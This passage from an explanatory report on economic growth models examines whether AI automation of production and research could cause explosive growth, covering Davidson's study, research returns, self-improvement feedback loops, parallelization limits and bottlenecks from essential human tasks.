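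If AI takes over a fraction f of the work people do, capital's exponent rises from α to α + f·β and labor's falls from β to (1−f)·β. In the table, α is 0.4, β is 0.5, and the fixed input's exponent is 0.1.

| Fraction of human work automated | Capital's exponent | Long-run growth | If capital becomes 1.6% more productive a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.67·g_A | 1.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 1.9·g_A | 3.0% |
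| 0.8 | 0.8 | 4·g_A | 6.4% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 9·g_A | 14.4% |

The growth rate rises with automation but is constant at any given level of automation. Full automation multiplies the growth rate by 13.5, and almost all of that gain comes from automating the second half of the work. Even then, growth stays below 30 percent a year unless capital productivity grows at a rate, g_A, of at least 3.3 percent a year. With full automation, growth would be 4·g_A if the exponent on the fixed input were 0.2, and 19·g_A if it were 0.05. The increase in growth is somewhat smaller if technology improves labor as well as capital.

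Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* describes the transition in more detail. At first, computers do only the few jobs where they have the greatest advantage over people. Most people work at other jobs, where better computers make them more productive, so wages rise. Later, computers take over most jobs, and wages can fall as fast as computer prices do. The economy grows faster, but consumption per intelligent worker, human or machine, falls because there are so many more of them, according to the paper's abstract.

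Hanson separated computers from other capital and assumed that their productivity doubles every two years, as Moore's law describes. Davidson reports that in this model, full automation of labor by computers raises growth from 4.3 to 45 percent a year. Erdil and Besiroglu give about 40 percent for the later rate and describe it as similar to the rate at which computing capacity improves. Doubling every two years is growth of 41 percent a year, so the estimate depends heavily on Moore's law continuing after computers have taken over human work. Hanson presented the model as conservative because it takes technological progress as given, but slower hardware improvement would greatly lower the result.

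### Models that do not give acceleration

Davidson found that growth accelerates in almost all the models he examined if machines can perfectly substitute for workers. In the model with a fixed input and technology determined outside the model, growth is faster but does not accelerate. Results vary more among models of growth through investment. In Arrow's model, where workers learn by using new equipment, output with AI robots becomes proportional to K^(1+γ(1−α)). The exponent is above 1 for any positive amount of learning, so growth accelerates. In Lucas's model, growth accelerates if people's skills, or the equivalent in AI systems, keep improving, but with a fixed input the growth rate rises only once.

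In Frankel's model, AI robots make no difference to growth, because additional workers of any kind add nothing to output. Davidson thought it absurd that extra workers would add nothing, so he gave the result little weight. He acknowledged that economists designed none of these investment models with AI in mind, and that the models' predictions of acceleration could be side effects of their equations. He found the prediction more convincing in models based on research, because AI that can do research obviously affects the pace of discovery.

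*Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a literature review by Trammell and Korinek (2023, revised 2025), reached a similar conclusion. It found consistently across models that full automation of production alone, so that machines can make more machines, would dramatically raise growth and lower labor's share of income. This is not independent confirmation, because Davidson relied on an earlier draft of the review and both economists reviewed drafts of his study. All these models also share assumptions that nobody has been able to test, since no economy has ever had machines that can replace workers in general. The models' agreement shows that the conclusion does not depend on a particular theory of growth, but it is much weaker evidence about how a real economy would behave.

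### How capable the AI would have to be

The models differ on what AI would be sufficient for explosive growth. Davidson set aside obstacles the models leave out, such as regulation, and weighed three possibilities.

- AI might raise the capital share past the point where growth starts to accelerate, which is about 0.75 in the Cobb-Douglas model. He gave this limited weight because the threshold disappears when σ can differ from 1. But he did not dismiss it, since the Cobb-Douglas equation describes the last hundred years of growth fairly well.
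- AI might raise σ above 1. In his reading, explosive growth is then plausible if this happens in either goods production or research, and likely if it happens in both. He gave this more weight, but noted that the models assume capital replaces labor equally well throughout the economy, when in fact some jobs are much easier to automate than others.
- AI might automate tasks very quickly, one after another. Davidson gave this the most weight, although the model behind it assumes that workers who lose a task move at once to another and says little about where new tasks come from.

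He concluded that explosive growth would require AI that substantially speeds up the automation of a very wide range of tasks, including producing goods and services, doing research, and putting new technologies to use. A chatbot that made office workers somewhat more productive would not be enough, and neither would AI that did excellent research if people still had to build and install everything it designed. Both AI software and robotics would have to advance very quickly.

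For his forecasts, Davidson replaced this description with a simpler one, the virtual worker. This is AI, either one system or several working together, that can do any task a top human worker could do remotely. He did not require it to have a body because he believed that such AI would probably lead quickly to the necessary robots, though he did not argue for this in the study. He called the virtual worker an "extremely rough-and-ready answer". It might not be enough for explosive growth, or something less capable might be enough.

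Davidson thought growth could accelerate without AI substituting perfectly for human workers. With an elasticity of substitution (σ) above 1, growth can accelerate even if machines are much worse than people at some jobs, so that replacing the last workers takes far more capital than replacing the first. Growth can also rise while people still do part of the work, if AI automates the rest quickly enough. But an elasticity above 1 is a demanding condition, because it implies that an economy could keep producing with no workers at all, however much capital that took. A task that only people can do, and that nothing else can replace, would make that impossible.

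## Whether automated research overcomes ideas getting harder to find

Models with full automation give accelerating growth partly because machines do research in addition to other work. A critic can object that research has been getting harder so quickly that even huge numbers of machine researchers could not speed it up for long. The main evidence that research has been getting harder is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. The paper compares the growth of technology with the growth of research effort, both for the American economy over about 80 years and for separate industries from agriculture to semiconductors. In this literature an "idea" is a discovery that raises income by a fixed percentage, so ideas can become harder to find even while scientists publish more papers.

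Their estimate of φ for the whole economy is −2.1, which gives the earlier figure that each doubling of technology multiplies the research needed by 8.6. If twice as many researchers find twice as many ideas, research effort has to grow 3.1 times as fast as technology to keep technology's growth rate constant. If technology grows 1.6 percent a year, it rises almost fivefold in a century, and research effort has to rise about 137-fold. For technology to grow 30 percent a year, research effort has to rise 2.3-fold every year, or about 3,400-fold in a decade.

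Davidson conceded that extrapolating the last century's returns to research suggests even 3 percent growth in income per person will be hard to achieve. But he argued that steady progress needs only exponential growth in research effort. With full automation, he said, effort would grow super-exponentially along with the stock of machines, faster than the number of human researchers could.

The table illustrates this with the same saving rate, wear and starting capital as the earlier table of times until 30 percent growth. The last column shows the growth of research effort divided by 3.1.

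| Level of technology | Growth of machines and AI researchers per year | Technology growth this can sustain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| 2 | 11.7% | 3.8% |
| 4 | 28.3% | 9.1% |
| 8 | 61.7% | 19.9% |

Research is 8.6 times harder in each row than in the row above, but the number of AI researchers grows so much faster that technology speeds up anyway. In this model, a more negative φ delays the acceleration but doesn't prevent it.

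### When machines do the research and people make the goods

This answer depends on machines that produce goods as well as ideas. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, considered an economy that has automated all of its research but still relies on people to produce goods:

Y = A·L

dA/dt = A^φ·K

Capital K does the research and grows through investment, and the number of workers L is constant. Suppose that technology doubles:

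1. Output doubles, because each worker produces twice as much.
2. Investment doubles, so in time the stock of machines doing research doubles too.
3. With φ at −2.1, steady progress requires 8.6 times as much research. The growth rate of technology therefore falls to 2/8.6, or 23 percent of what it was.

In the long run, the growth rate in this model is proportional to A^φ. It rises without limit if φ is above 0, stays constant if φ is 0, and falls if φ is below 0. With a constant number of human researchers, φ would have to be above 1 for growth to accelerate. The threshold is lower here because higher output funds more research. But the estimate of φ for the whole economy is far below either threshold. Davidson discusses this problem as "search limits".

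In his main text, Davidson found the objection about diminishing returns to research unconvincing, because models of full automation already include them. In his appendix, which also covers search limits, he found it partially convincing. Both ratings are defensible, since the first concerns machines that do everything and the second also covers machines that do only research.

### Davidson's four replies

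Davidson accepted that automating all research might not cause explosive growth, but he still expected that it would, for four reasons that vary widely in strength.

Growth would rise at least for a time, because research effort would increase quickly while machines were taking over. Suppose technology is improving by 1.6 percent a year, and research effort jumps 17-fold and then stays constant. Technology then grows by about 30 percent a year at first. With φ at −2.1, this rate halves within about 15 months and falls to 3 percent after ten years. Technology doubles over the decade, instead of rising by about a sixth. This reply is correct, but the boom it describes is short unless research effort keeps more than doubling every year.

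Davidson found another reply the most convincing. Learning how to automate a task is a kind of research, so AI researchers could learn to automate the production of goods. Growth would then accelerate whatever the value of φ, as in the table above. This reply is strong because it does not need a favorable φ, but it drops the assumption that made the case hard, which is that the production of goods is not automated. If research on automation also gets harder as it advances, AI researchers might slow down before they automate the last jobs. The estimate for the whole economy does not show how hard it is to automate physical work.

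Once machines can produce goods, growth may depend little on better technology. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) describes GATE, an Epoch AI model that leaves out economy-wide productivity gains and any explosion in AI software that needs no additional computing power. Growth still accelerates sharply in most of their simulations, because investment multiplies the number of AI workers. However, in the default simulation the world economy grows by 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho considered extremely unlikely.

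Davidson also noted that φ may be much higher in the industries that build AI. If it is above 0 there, the number of AI systems people can build from a given amount of output could grow super-exponentially, and those systems could then do research for every other industry. Bloom and co-authors estimated φ at 0.8 for computer hardware, and Davidson took an estimate of 0.85 for machine-learning software from data in a 2020 study by Besiroglu. With φ at 0.8, each doubling of hardware performance raises the research needed for steady progress by only 15 percent, and a millionfold improvement raises it 16-fold. If φ were 0.8 throughout the economy in the hard case, each doubling of technology would raise the growth rate by 74 percent instead of cutting it by 77 percent.

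These estimates show that a negative φ for the whole economy does not rule out explosive growth through AI research. As Davidson said, they do not show that such growth is likely. The reply also depends on two estimates from past decades, and newer figures for AI software are less favorable.

The weakest reply is that φ may change. Some papers find values above 0, and Agrawal and co-authors (2019) describe how AI assistance in research could raise φ. But φ would have to rise by more than 2 to reach the threshold in the hard case, and there is no particular reason to expect it to rise that much rather than fall.

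### Loops within AI research

Since 2021, much of this work has concentrated on AI software, where a feedback loop might run without new factories. In the simplest version, AI systems do all the research on AI software. Better software then lets developers run more AI researchers on the same computers, and these researchers improve the software further. Progress accelerates if

λ/(1−φ) > 1

with λ and φ as in the equation for new ideas. The ratio on the left is the return to research, meaning the percentage by which software improves over the long run for each percent of growth in research effort. If λ is 1, a φ of 0.85 gives a return of 6.7, a φ of 0 gives exactly 1, and the estimate of −2.1 for the whole economy gives 0.32.

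In Forethought's 2025 report *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson compared the rate of software improvement with the growth of research effort, which they measured by the number of human researchers in the field. They found that software has probably improved faster than effort has grown, which would put the return to research above 1. In that case, the first AI systems that can do all of AI development might produce much better systems within months, even with a fixed amount of computing power.

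Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives odds for three separate loops. Each figure is the probability that the loop could keep AI progress accelerating by itself:

- Better AI software: about 50 percent.
- Better chip technology: about 65 percent.
- Producing more chips: about 80 percent.

The probability that overall progress accelerates is higher than any one of these figures, because all three loops can operate at once. The odds are judgments based on qualitative reasoning. The loop with the highest odds also needs the most physical construction, so it is probably the slowest.

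*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) works out when such loops together overcome diminishing returns. Its model has two kinds of feedback: advances in one area of research speed up others, and higher output funds more research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) explains the condition using a matrix of how much a 1 percent improvement in each input speeds up the growth of every other input. Progress accelerates if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, a single number for the strength of the whole network, is above 1.

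To see why the connections between sectors matter, suppose that a 1 percent improvement in either software or chip design speeds up research in that sector by 0.5 percent and in the other by 0.6 percent. Neither sector can accelerate alone, because 0.5 is below 1. But if both improve by 1 percent, research in each speeds up by 1.1 percent, so they accelerate together. Davidson had argued in 2021 that a favorable φ in a few industries could be enough, and this mathematics makes his argument more precise.

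In a simple simulation that Davidson and colleagues matched to trends in AI progress, growth becomes infinite within six years if AI takes over all software research and only 5 percent of the work in other sectors. Bottlenecks do not change this result if tasks are automated fast enough. The simulation starts with software research already fully automated, so it cannot be used to estimate when that will happen. It is also not independent support for the 2021 study, because Davidson is an author of both.

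### Whether the loop already sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues asked whether AI systems already speed up AI research enough for progress to accelerate without more staff or computing power. Tom Cunningham works at METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, and most of his co-authors are university economists. They concluded that the feedback is probably still too weak but getting stronger. By their condition, the loop sustains itself if the product of three quantities is above 1:

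- The return to research, which they put at about 1. Algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computing power it takes to reach a given capability, has roughly tripled each year. The number of staff at AI companies and the computing power they use for experiments have grown at about the same rate.
- The gain in research effort from more capable AI, for which they found almost no direct evidence.
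- The gain in capability from better algorithms, which they put at about 6.5. This means that a 2.7-fold rise in algorithmic efficiency adds 6.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many AI tests into one score.

With these values, the loop sustains itself if each additional point on the index raises research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8, from the AI company Anthropic, scores one point higher than its predecessor, Opus 4.7. The condition would hold at Anthropic if switching to the newer model made research there at least 15 percent more productive.

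To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. At that time, studies had not established that AI sped up engineers at all. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain from using Claude, which over 16 points is ln 4 / 16, or about 9 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues thought the fourfold figure was very likely an overestimate. Surveys by METR found gains of only 1.4-fold to twofold, which would give 2 to 4 percent per point. To reach the 15 percent threshold, research effort would have had to rise almost 12-fold over the 16 points.

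The result depends heavily on how fast algorithms are improving, and other estimates in the paper differ widely. Gundlach and co-authors (2025) found that efficiency in the main phase of training improves 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest. Whitfill and co-authors (2025) put the yearly improvement for all of AI development at 3.5-fold, and Ho (2026) put it at tenfold. The table shows the result for each estimate, assuming research effort still triples every year.

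| Yearly improvement in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Gain in research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.4 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold (Cunningham and colleagues' choice) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

The loop is already strong enough if algorithms improve tenfold a year and the fourfold gain is real, but not under any of the other estimates. Growth in research effort is uncertain too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is now growing more than threefold a year, the return to research is lower than the table shows, unless algorithms are also improving faster.

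The current figure may also be higher than the 9 percent average. If the whole fourfold gain came during the last eight of the 16 points, the gain would be about 17 percent per point, just above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues noted that the gains have been rising. They cited a test in which Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of human researchers. Models from 2025 made the better decision half of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 percent of the time in April 2026.

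A second method is less favorable. If research effort depends on the number and quality of AI researchers, the gain per index point equals the share of research spending that goes to running AI systems, multiplied by a factor for how much quality matters compared with numbers. Cunningham and colleagues put this factor at 0.15 to 0.3, based on older studies. At 0.3, the gain would reach 15 percent only if about half of all research spending went to running AI researchers. At 0.15, it would fall slightly short even if all of it did. Companies publish almost no data on this share, so outsiders can't yet do the calculation properly.

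This analysis is compatible with the simulation by Davidson and colleagues, which shares an author, Basil Halperin. The simulation describes an economy that has fully automated software research, while the 9 percent estimate describes companies where people still do much of it. Cunningham and colleagues also left out the feedback loops that run through higher output, because they expected these to be slower.

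### From better AI to faster economic growth

Even a self-sustaining loop in AI research might not speed up the economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which help produce other goods and services. The loop requires only the narrow kind. AI could become very good at software and mathematics, where computers can check results quickly, but improve slowly at work that is harder to check. Algorithms would then advance faster and faster while output barely changed, much as in the economy that automates research but not production. Narrow progress might still lead to broad capabilities, for instance if AI researchers discovered algorithms that learn new kinds of work from very few examples.

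A loop can also stall within AI research. Suppose training a model takes two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that process's computing needs to zero, training would still need half as much computing power as before, so efficiency would double and then stop improving. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, and expect such spurts because AI will probably help much more with some parts of training than with others.

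Some algorithms also pay off only in large training runs. Gundlach and co-authors found faster progress at large scale, which suggests that AI researchers on a fixed number of computers would eventually run out of useful improvements. But companies may have looked for methods that suit large runs because their computing power was growing. If it stopped growing, they or their AI researchers might look for methods that suit smaller runs.

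The condition for acceleration also doesn't determine how fast it happens. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adds a delay between an improvement in AI and the faster research that results, because developers have to evaluate, train and deploy each new system.

### How many researchers can work at once

The models above assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds up research by the same proportion, however many there already are. Trammell (2026) considers this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. Two teams that make the same discovery add only one idea, so additional researchers help only if they can divide the work, do it at the same time and combine the results. No number of engineers with today's tools could double the productivity of a robot factory within ten minutes, because they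 have to find, build and test improvements one after another.

In Trammell's model, effective research effort equals the smaller of two quantities: the total amount of research input, and the amount that existing methods of dividing and coordinating work can use. He calls these methods parallelization technology. Automation leads to different outcomes depending on how fast they improve:

- If they improve at least as fast as research input grows, the usual models are right.
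- If they improve more slowly than research input but faster than technology in general, growth still explodes, but more slowly.
- If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate but does not make it keep rising.

This weakens Eth and Davidson's inference from past data. If software had improved more slowly than research input, progress on fixed computing power would not explode in Trammell's model either. But if software has improved faster, as Eth and Davidson found, the outcome still depends on how quickly parallelization technology improves, which researchers have barely studied.

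Trammell still thinks automating research will probably cause a technological explosion. Copies of an AI system can start with the same knowledge and share all their results, which could let far more of them work together than people can. He sees this as a large one-time gain, after which the limit could apply again. AI researchers could also speed up progress by becoming more intelligent or by approaching problems in more varied ways than human teams do.

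In an early measurement of how quickly returns fall as spending on automated researchers rises, METR had AI agents, which work through tasks by themselves, try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending. Human labor cost about $2,500 for each 1 percent gain in speed, and its returns fell much more slowly. Cunningham and colleagues read this as a sign that agents quickly use up the easy improvements. However, the agents' results come from a single run.

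Trammell suggested giving the same kind of task to larger and larger groups of agents and measuring how much progress each group makes in a fixed period. This experiment would separate the inefficiency of having many agents work at once from the rising difficulty of the problem.

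## Whether a few tasks left to humans would hold growth back

An essential task is one whose output nothing else can fully replace. If people have to keep doing some essential tasks, the results for full automation no longer hold, because the whole economy may grow only as fast as those tasks improve. Aghion and colleagues set out the standard model of this problem in a 2017 paper, published as a book chapter in 2019. The paper also describes the economy that automates only its research.

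### An economy made of tasks

In the model, production takes a very large number of tasks. Workers do a task until someone automates it, and from then on machines do it. The elasticity of substitution σ now describes how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Aghion and colleagues set it below 1, so a fixed amount of any one task limits output, however well people and machines perform the rest. The equation is simplest when σ is 0.5. If people do a fraction h of the tasks and machines do the others, output is

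Y = A / ((1−h)²/K + h²/L)

The denominator is the sum of a term for machine tasks, (1−h)²/K, and a term for human tasks, h²/L. Adding capital shrinks the first term toward zero but doesn't change the second, so output can never rise above A·L/h².

Davidson explains this with a cheese sandwich. Making one takes three steps: making the bread, making the cheese and putting them together. If machines speed up the first two steps a hundredfold but a person still has to do the third, the number of sandwiches depends on how fast that person works. The bottleneck also depends on what people want. If they were just as happy to eat bread and cheese separately, automating the first two steps would be enough.

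Agriculture went through the same change on a larger scale. A few hundred years ago it was a very large share of the economy, so better farming sped up overall growth. Machines then made food plentiful, people valued additional food less, and its price fell. Farming employed 41 percent of American workers in 1900, 16 percent in 1945 and 2 percent in 2000, according to government figures in QOSHE's *Every automation wave in history created more jobs than it destroyed* (2026). Doubling farm productivity again would now hardly affect total output. Economists call this pattern Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who observed in 1967 that industries with fast productivity growth tend to shrink as a share of the economy while those with slow productivity growth expand.

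Computers are a more recent example. A chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s. But Jones and Tonetti report in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) that the share of American business income paid for the use of computers fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share should have risen.

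### Steady automation and a single batch

Suppose machines are so plentiful that output is close to A·L/h². If firms automate half of the remaining human tasks at once, output eventually roughly quadruples, because each remaining task gets twice as many workers and only half as many tasks limit output. Growth speeds up while firms build the machines, then returns to its old rate.

To keep growing this way, the economy must keep automating new batches of tasks. Automating 1 percent of the remaining tasks every year raises output by about 2 percent a year, even if nothing else improves and some tasks always remain. This could explain why growth has stayed steady through two centuries of automation. In a simulation by Aghion and colleagues, growth holds at 2 percent while the fraction of tasks done by machines approaches 100 percent. Capital's share of income stays at about one-third because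 the goods that machines make keep getting cheaper, and workers earn the other two-thirds for an ever-smaller fraction of the tasks.

The explanation is less simple if machines also improve at the tasks they already do, because either growth or capital's share of income then generally rises over time. Aghion and colleagues roughly reproduced recent American data by alternating thirty-year periods with and without new automation, but they chose the periods to get that result.

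Jones and Tonetti provide evidence that growth depends on continuing to automate new tasks. They estimate that machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each performs, so growth comes from moving tasks from people to machines. If firms had automated nothing new after 1950, but existing machines had still improved as they did, American business would have lost at least 87 percent of its productivity growth up to 2023. These figures are rough because they measured past automation by having ChatGPT list the tasks in each industry and judge when machines took them over. If ChatGPT overstated the pace of automation twofold, the estimated minimum gap between the improvement rates of machines and people in the business sector falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

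By the same estimates, the share of tasks that people do in American business fell from 67 percent in 1950 to 19 percent in 2023, or by about 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks each year. Davidson accepts that AI would not cause explosive growth if automation only continued at this pace. With σ at 0.5, 30 percent growth would require automating about 12 percent of the remaining tasks every year, roughly seven times as fast. People would also need to build the machines, and this limits long-run growth to s·A − δ, as in the AK model.

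The same reasoning applies to research. Automating a single batch of research tasks raises the level of technology but not its long-run growth rate if φ is below 1. Steady automation raises the growth rate because a constant number of researchers concentrates on fewer and fewer tasks. With σ at 0.5 and φ at −2, automating 1 percent of the remaining research tasks a year adds about 0.7 percentage points to technology's growth rate. The gain is small because ideas quickly get harder to find.

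### What fits under the ceiling

This example shows how much growth is possible before the remaining human tasks stop it. Suppose σ is 0.5 and each task starts with an output of 1. People keep a tenth of the tasks, with no change in their productivity or in the number of workers on those tasks. Machines do the rest, and their output doubles every year. Total output is 1/(0.9/m + 0.1), where m is the output of each machine task.

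| Year | Total output | Growth during the year | Share of spending on human tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | – | 10% |
| 1 | 1.8 | 82% | 18% |
| 2 | 3.1 | 69% | 31% |
| 3 | 4.7 | 53% | 47% |
| 4 | 6.4 | 36% | 64% |
| 5 | 7.8 | 22% | 78% |
| 6 | 8.8 | 12% | 88% |
| Limit | 10 | 0% | 100% |

Output in this economy can rise at most tenfold, even if the machines doing 90 percent of the tasks become infinitely productive. Growth of 30 percent a year would reach that limit in less than nine years, so a forecast of 30 percent growth for several decades would be wrong. But a tenfold rise would take 78 years at 3 percent growth. In the table, growth stays above 30 percent for four years, so the economy goes through explosive growth before it reaches the limit.

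A surge of this kind requires fast automation as well as room for output to grow before it reaches the ceiling. If the output of machine tasks doubled every two years instead, growth would stay above 30 percent for only three years. If it rose by 30 percent a year or less, total growth would never exceed 30 percent. Davidson gives the example of an economy that ends up short of human carers. At first, care takes up a small share of spending while the quantities of everything else multiply. Eventually most spending goes to care, and improvements elsewhere hardly matter. One reviewer of his study based an objection on such shifts in spending. Davidson adds that the surge lasts longer if people are already much more productive at the remaining tasks than at the others.

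The tenfold limit is also low because it leaves out the movement of people into the remaining tasks when machines take their old jobs. If people did all the tasks at the start, and everyone could move into the last tenth and work there equally well, output on those tasks would rise tenfold. Total output could then rise 100-fold, which is more than 17 years of growth at 30 percent. The actual limit would be somewhere in between, since some moves, such as from accounting to nursing, take more than a year of training.

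### Replies to the objection

Davidson considers the objection about essential tasks partly convincing. He has several reasons to think it does not rule out explosive growth.

**Machines may eventually do every task.** People have a limited set of abilities, including learning new work quickly. A machine with all of them could do any task, including ones that do not exist yet. Before then, AI systems that can do most intellectual work could put enormous effort into automating the remaining tasks. This reply is sound if such AI arrives, but critics of the AI robot scenario dispute that it will. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing some work for at least several decades, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring an old building and running a kindergarten class.

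Growth can also keep accelerating without full automation if people automate a rising fraction of the remaining tasks each year. In Davidson's example, the share of tasks automated goes from 0 to 50, 80 and 95 percent. With σ at 0.5 and plentiful machines, the limit A·L/h² rises 4-fold in the first step, 6-fold in the next and 16-fold in the last. The machines also have to improve, because growth cannot stay above s·A − δ. Davidson thinks a rising fraction may be no less plausible than a constant one, but gives no evidence for either.

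If nobody can automate a task, firms may reorganize their work to produce the same thing without it, so it is risky to treat any particular job as a permanent limit on growth. Reorganizing helps less where customers want the task itself, as they may with a human carer.

**People differ in how much they want human workers.** Some people will always prefer a human carer, athlete or priest. Davidson argues that if just one group did not share this preference, its economy could grow explosively and eventually pull up growth for the whole world. A group that started with 1 percent of the world economy and grew 30 percent a year, while everyone else grew 3 percent, would need about 20 years to reach half of the world economy. World growth would then still be only about 16 percent a year. The group would also have to automate every other essential task and be free to acquire the land, energy and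 materials it needed.

In the model, the share of spending on automated tasks falls toward zero as the economy approaches the limit. Davidson thinks governments and other powerful groups would keep that share from vanishing, because machines could do the work that gives one group power over its rivals, such as developing weapons and controlling resources. If society always spends a fixed share of output on automated tasks, the economy follows the Cobb-Douglas equation, in which growth accelerates only if that share is above about 0.75. No state now spends close to three-quarters of its output on armed forces. A smaller fixed share would still raise growth, but growth would not keep accelerating. This reply therefore shows that the model exaggerates the limit, but not that growth would be explosive.

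### Tasks with a physical limit

An essential task can hold back growth even if machines do it. Aghion and colleagues consider the case where productivity improves a great deal in some tasks and very little in others. Computers became roughly 10^11 times faster between 1943 and 2016, while power plants improved only modestly. Carnot's theorem limits the fraction of heat that any engine can turn into work. A plant that uses steam at 600°C and releases heat at 25°C can convert at most 66 percent. If it already converts 45 percent, no invention can make it 1.5 times as efficient at those temperatures.

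In their example, an AI far more intelligent than people raises productivity without limit, but only in some tasks, so output depends on the others. This obstacle differs from search limits, which slow research itself. They also describe an AI that keeps improving itself at intellectual work. If physical work is essential, the AI's direct effect on output could be modest. Its indirect effect could be much larger, since it might find ways to improve physical work quickly, unless natural laws prevent this.

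Davidson agrees that productivity must eventually stop rising, but replies that growth could continue. If machines do every task, the economy can keep growing at a constant rate by building more of them, as in Nordhaus's model once technology stops improving. At current saving rates, 30 percent growth requires about four times today's output per unit of capital, so a physical limit on efficiency rules out explosive growth only if it keeps output per unit of capital below that level.

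This reply works for limits on efficiency, because a society that cannot improve its power plants can build more of them. It does not work for limits on quantity, such as the amount of land or sunlight.

Davidson also argues that productivity may be far from its ceiling. The economy contains a huge number of tasks, and if physical limits were close, we would expect a limit on at least one of them to have stopped overall productivity growth by now. This is only weak evidence, because in the model a task with limited productivity has little effect while it accounts for a small part of spending. It becomes a serious obstacle only after other goods have become cheap. A limit that people have hardly noticed over a century of 2 percent growth could matter within a few years at 30 percent.

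### How easily tasks can replace one another

The size of the ceiling depends mostly on σ. Jones and Tonetti derive a formula that uses each task's share of total cost. If the tasks that machines cannot improve have a cost share c, infinite productivity in all the others multiplies output by

(1/c)^(σ/(1−σ))

The table applies this formula. It assumes that workers do not move between tasks, so each figure is lower than it would be if they did.

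| σ between tasks | c = two-thirds | c = one-tenth | c = one-twentieth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (Jones and Tonetti's choice) | 1.2 | 2.7 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 10 | 20 |
| About 0.6 (the default in Epoch AI's GATE model) | 1.9 | 35 | 100 |
| 0.75 | 3.4 | 1,000 | 8,000 |

The column for two-thirds describes AI that does all intellectual work infinitely well, if that work accounts for half of what employers pay workers. With σ at 0.3, output rises by slightly less than 20 percent in total. Doing the same for software alone, about 2 percent of the American economy, raises output by less than 1 percent. With σ at 0.75, automating all intellectual work more than triples output. With σ at 1 or above, no task is essential and output has no ceiling.

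Jones and Tonetti chose 0.3 based on studies of how easily capital replaces labor. One survey found an average of 0.3, and other studies give values between 0.4 and 0.7. These estimates should be higher than σ between tasks, because firms can respond to higher wages by automating more tasks. However, the estimates come from a period when machines could not do most human work, and nobody has measured how easily people could do without the last few human tasks.

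Epoch AI's GATE model uses a higher σ and produces much faster growth. Potlogea and Ho had expected essential tasks to hold growth back more than they did. In the default simulation, growth can pass 20 percent a year when AI can do only 30 percent of tasks, and it passes 30 percent when AI can do 50 to 70 percent. The remaining tasks still limit output. With σ at about 0.6, infinite productivity in 30 percent of tasks would raise output by about 70 percent, or 150 percent if workers moved to the other tasks. The larger gain equals about five years of 20 percent growth, so the fast growth would end unless AI automated more tasks.

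Potlogea and Ho then made the model more cautious in three ways. Workers could not move between tasks, investors did not know how much AI could eventually automate, and AI developers received only part of the value they created. Growth was still 12 percent a year when AI could do 40 percent of tasks, but it became explosive only around full automation. The model implies far more investment than is happening. According to its default simulation, the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about a quarter of GWP, while the plan for OpenAI's Stargate data centers was $500 billion. Allowing for investors' uncertainty and the value developers don't receive lowers the figure only to about 15 percent of GWP. Investors may be making a large mistake, but the model is at least as likely to leave out something they know about. Potlogea and Ho conclude that nobody should be nearly certain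 that explosive growth will happen or that it won't.

Jones and Tonetti run two simulations in which AI automates research as well as production. Machines improve relative to people as fast as they have in American business as a whole in one simulation, and as fast as they have in the computer industry in the other.

| | Machines improve as in all business | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
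|---|---|---|
| Growth per year at the start, in 2020 | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% in 2075 | Above 6% in 2030, nearly 10% in 2040 |
| If machines eventually do every task | Growth explodes, but not for at least 75 years | Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 |
| If people always keep 3 percent of tasks | Same path for about 75 years, then growth falls | Growth rises, then falls |

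The first simulation is very close to the boundary between steady and explosive growth. Jones and Tonetti measure the strength of the feedback with a number Φ, and growth explodes if Φ is above 1. If human tasks become ever fewer but never disappear, long-run growth in income per person is Φ·n/(1−Φ), where n is population growth. They estimate a Φ of 0.95, which gives growth of 19 percent a year if population grows by 1 percent a year. A Φ of 0.90 would give 9 percent. With a constant population, long-run growth would be zero at either value. Essential tasks delay the acceleration so much that incomes in 2060 are only 13 percent above the current trend.

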